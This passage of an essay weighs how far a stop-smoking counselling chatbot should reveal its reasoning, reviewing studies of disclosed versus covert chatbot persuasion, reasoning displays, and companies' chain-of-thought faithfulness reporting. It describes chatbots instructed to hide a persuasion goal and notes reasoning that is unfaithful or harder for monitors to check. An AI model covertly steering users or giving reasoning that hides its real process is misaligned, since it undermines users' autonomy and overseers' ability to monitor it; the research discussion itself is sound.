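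Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen present as Floridi's main opponent, argues more generally that accuracy matters more than explainability. He points out that medicine already relies on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands. On this view, the smoker needs to know how likely the chatbot is to help or harm him, but not why it chose a reflection.

This argument is good when applied to a drug with strong trial results, but no study has yet shown that a chatbot's counselling steps help people quit. A smoker also has more reason to care how a conversation is meant to influence him, because it works through his own judgement, while a drug works in much the same way whether or not the patient approves of its mechanism.

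Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some counselling clients see the model's analysis of them and others don't. The closest study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), is about companionship. Its 22 adult participants chatted for a month with a chatbot called Day, then saw its profiles of them, its strategies and its goal for each conversation. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend letting people see such information on request. Because participants saw it only after the month of conversations, the study can't show how seeing it during a conversation would have affected that conversation.

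### Covert and open persuasion

One argument for disclosure is that people can better resist persuasion they know about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with 1,500 adults in the UK, who each talked briefly to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone and was instructed to persuade with facts and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions.

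| Notice | Shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Seeing the instructions protected people's autonomy but harmed rapport. It halved the effect and led people to argue back more, but they also rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about five points colder on a 100-point scale.

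These effects may differ in size in counselling. The instructions people read included an order to conceal the goal, which could make any chatbot look manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that disclosing an intention adds little when it is already obvious. A man who opens a stop-smoking app knows that it is meant to get him to stop. He may not know that it will focus on his reasons for stopping and say little about his reasons for smoking, and his reaction to learning that is harder to predict.

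Another experiment seems at first to point the other way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

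But the covert and open conversations differed in more than disclosure. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When it did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The result suggests that a sustained argument persuades people more than passing remarks do, even when they can tell the chatbot is trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the argument the same and varied only the notice, so their experiment is better evidence of what disclosure does.

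People use a stop-smoking chatbot to talk about smoking, so it wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They paid the same pool of users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions modelled on the covert ones. It presented social media favourably to half of the users and gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden steering can therefore work when it concerns the topic of the conversation. This doesn't show that it would work on smoking, since people can change their opinion of social media without giving anything up.

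When the chatbot's aim was hidden, people were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They trusted it as much as other users did.

### Would a clearer display help?

A developer might hope to avoid the choice by presenting the reasoning better. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 18 people study DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a maths problem, a reading question and a logic puzzle. Each person saw one problem as raw text and the other two in interactive displays, which divided the reasoning into labelled phases with short summaries. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for ease was 4 for the raw text and 5 or 6 for the displays. People also described the model's strategy somewhat better with the displays.

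They were no better at judging whether the answer was right. With the raw text, 17 of the 18 judged it correctly, compared with 17 and 16 for the two displays. The questions were too easy to show much of a difference. Felder and colleagues say that their system doesn't test whether the reasoning reflects how the model works. A second model wrote the summaries and labels, and it could add its own mistakes.

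Such a display is less necessary for counselling steps, since the smoker could read one of MIThinker's thoughts in a minute or two. He is more likely to struggle with the terms "sustain talk" and "precontemplation" than with the length. A plain-language version would help him, as long as it kept the plan.

Understanding the text may still not change what people do. PaperTrail, an interface for checking a model's answers about scientific papers, breaks each answer into separate claims and marks those that the papers don't support. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested it with 26 researchers at NASA, who each edited one draft written by a language model using PaperTrail and another using ordinary source citations. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

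reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer version).

People reported significantly less trust in the model with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 out of 7). They still kept about as much of its text, and the difference in reliance was not significant (0.75 versus 0.73).

This doesn't prove the participants ignored the warnings. Someone who checked a claim, found it correct and left it alone would count as relying on the model, and 26 people are too few to rule out a moderate change. More than half also complained about the time limit of around 20 minutes. PaperTrail shows evidence for claims rather than a model's reasoning, so it is only a loose guide to how the smoker would behave. It is more relevant to his supervisor, who would also be checking a model's text under time pressure and might become more sceptical without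 intervening more often.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a tool that shows people designing an emotional-support chatbot which personality traits it is likely to have. Without the tool, the designers misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Seeing the predictions increased their trust but didn't change their designs in the ways the researchers had expected.

### What companies show and disclose

The developer of a counselling chatbot may not have all the reasoning to show. If the chatbot works like MindfulMI, the developer has the counsellor's thought in full. But if a commercial reasoning model then writes the reply, it may first produce a chain of thought that its maker withholds. A smoker who could read all of the counsellor's thought might still not see the model's chain of thought.

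In 2025, Felder and colleagues described DeepSeek-R1 as one of the few reasoning models that revealed their complete reasoning. Cox and colleagues report that commercial chatbots increasingly show short statements of their aims or values, which may have little to do with how the chatbots produce their replies. A user who opens a panel labelled "thinking" can't assume that it contains the model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that companies have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

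As of mid-October 2026, none of the three companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published a full set of faithfulness tests for their models' reasoning. Anthropic reports a score for unfaithful thinking, and that score has been improving in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and substantially harder to monitor overall. Google DeepMind doesn't regularly include faithfulness tests in its safety reports, though it has studied faithfulness elsewhere.

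Because the companies use different tests, a developer can't rank the models by these results. The disclosures are also meant mainly to show whether monitors can catch harmful behaviour, such as an AI agent exceeding its instructions. They don't show whether "he is afraid of losing his break" influenced the reply. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, so that they can check the companies' results without the text being made public. A counselling service could similarly let independent MI experts audit its stored steps.

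### Different text for different readers

The four choices don't have to apply to the whole step. The client is best placed to correct the part that describes him, and MI has a way to offer it to him. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) includes a standard distinction between persuading someone and persuading with permission. A counsellor has permission if the client asks for an opinion or agrees to hear one, or if the counsellor words it so that the client is free to ignore it. The chatbot could ask, "I've made some notes on what you've told me. Would you like to see them and tell me what I've got wrong?"

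This would let the smoker see the reasoning when he wants to, without putting analysis above every message. He might still accept a wrong guess because it sounded right. Asking him to describe his own motives before he opens the notes could help, although an AI's reasoning still swayed the hiring managers after they had made their own decisions. The reply writer should also use the same notes, so that a correction changes the next reply.

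The plan is harder to show turn by turn, because a line such as "now reflect his need for a break" would make the reflection sound like a technique. The service could instead explain its method once, at the start: "This chatbot is designed to help you stop smoking. It will ask more about your reasons for stopping than your reasons for smoking." This is more honest than labelling the chatbot only as "AI", and more specific than promising to be supportive. The explanation might make the chatbot less effective, as the instructions did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If it did, some of the chatbot's influence must have depended on the smoker being unaware of it, which would be a poor reason to withhold the explanation.

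A supervisor needs the full text, including the blunt wording, to check the plan against the conversation. The smoker should know that the supervisor can read it, and he should be able to ask for it too. The case for letting a clinician see material first is stronger for something like a sign that a client may be at risk of suicide than for a note such as "he is ambivalent", which rarely needs careful explanation. The young people in Poulsen and colleagues' workshops were most uneasy about a chatbot presenting a finding like suicide risk by itself. A clinician could raise it with the client and explain it.
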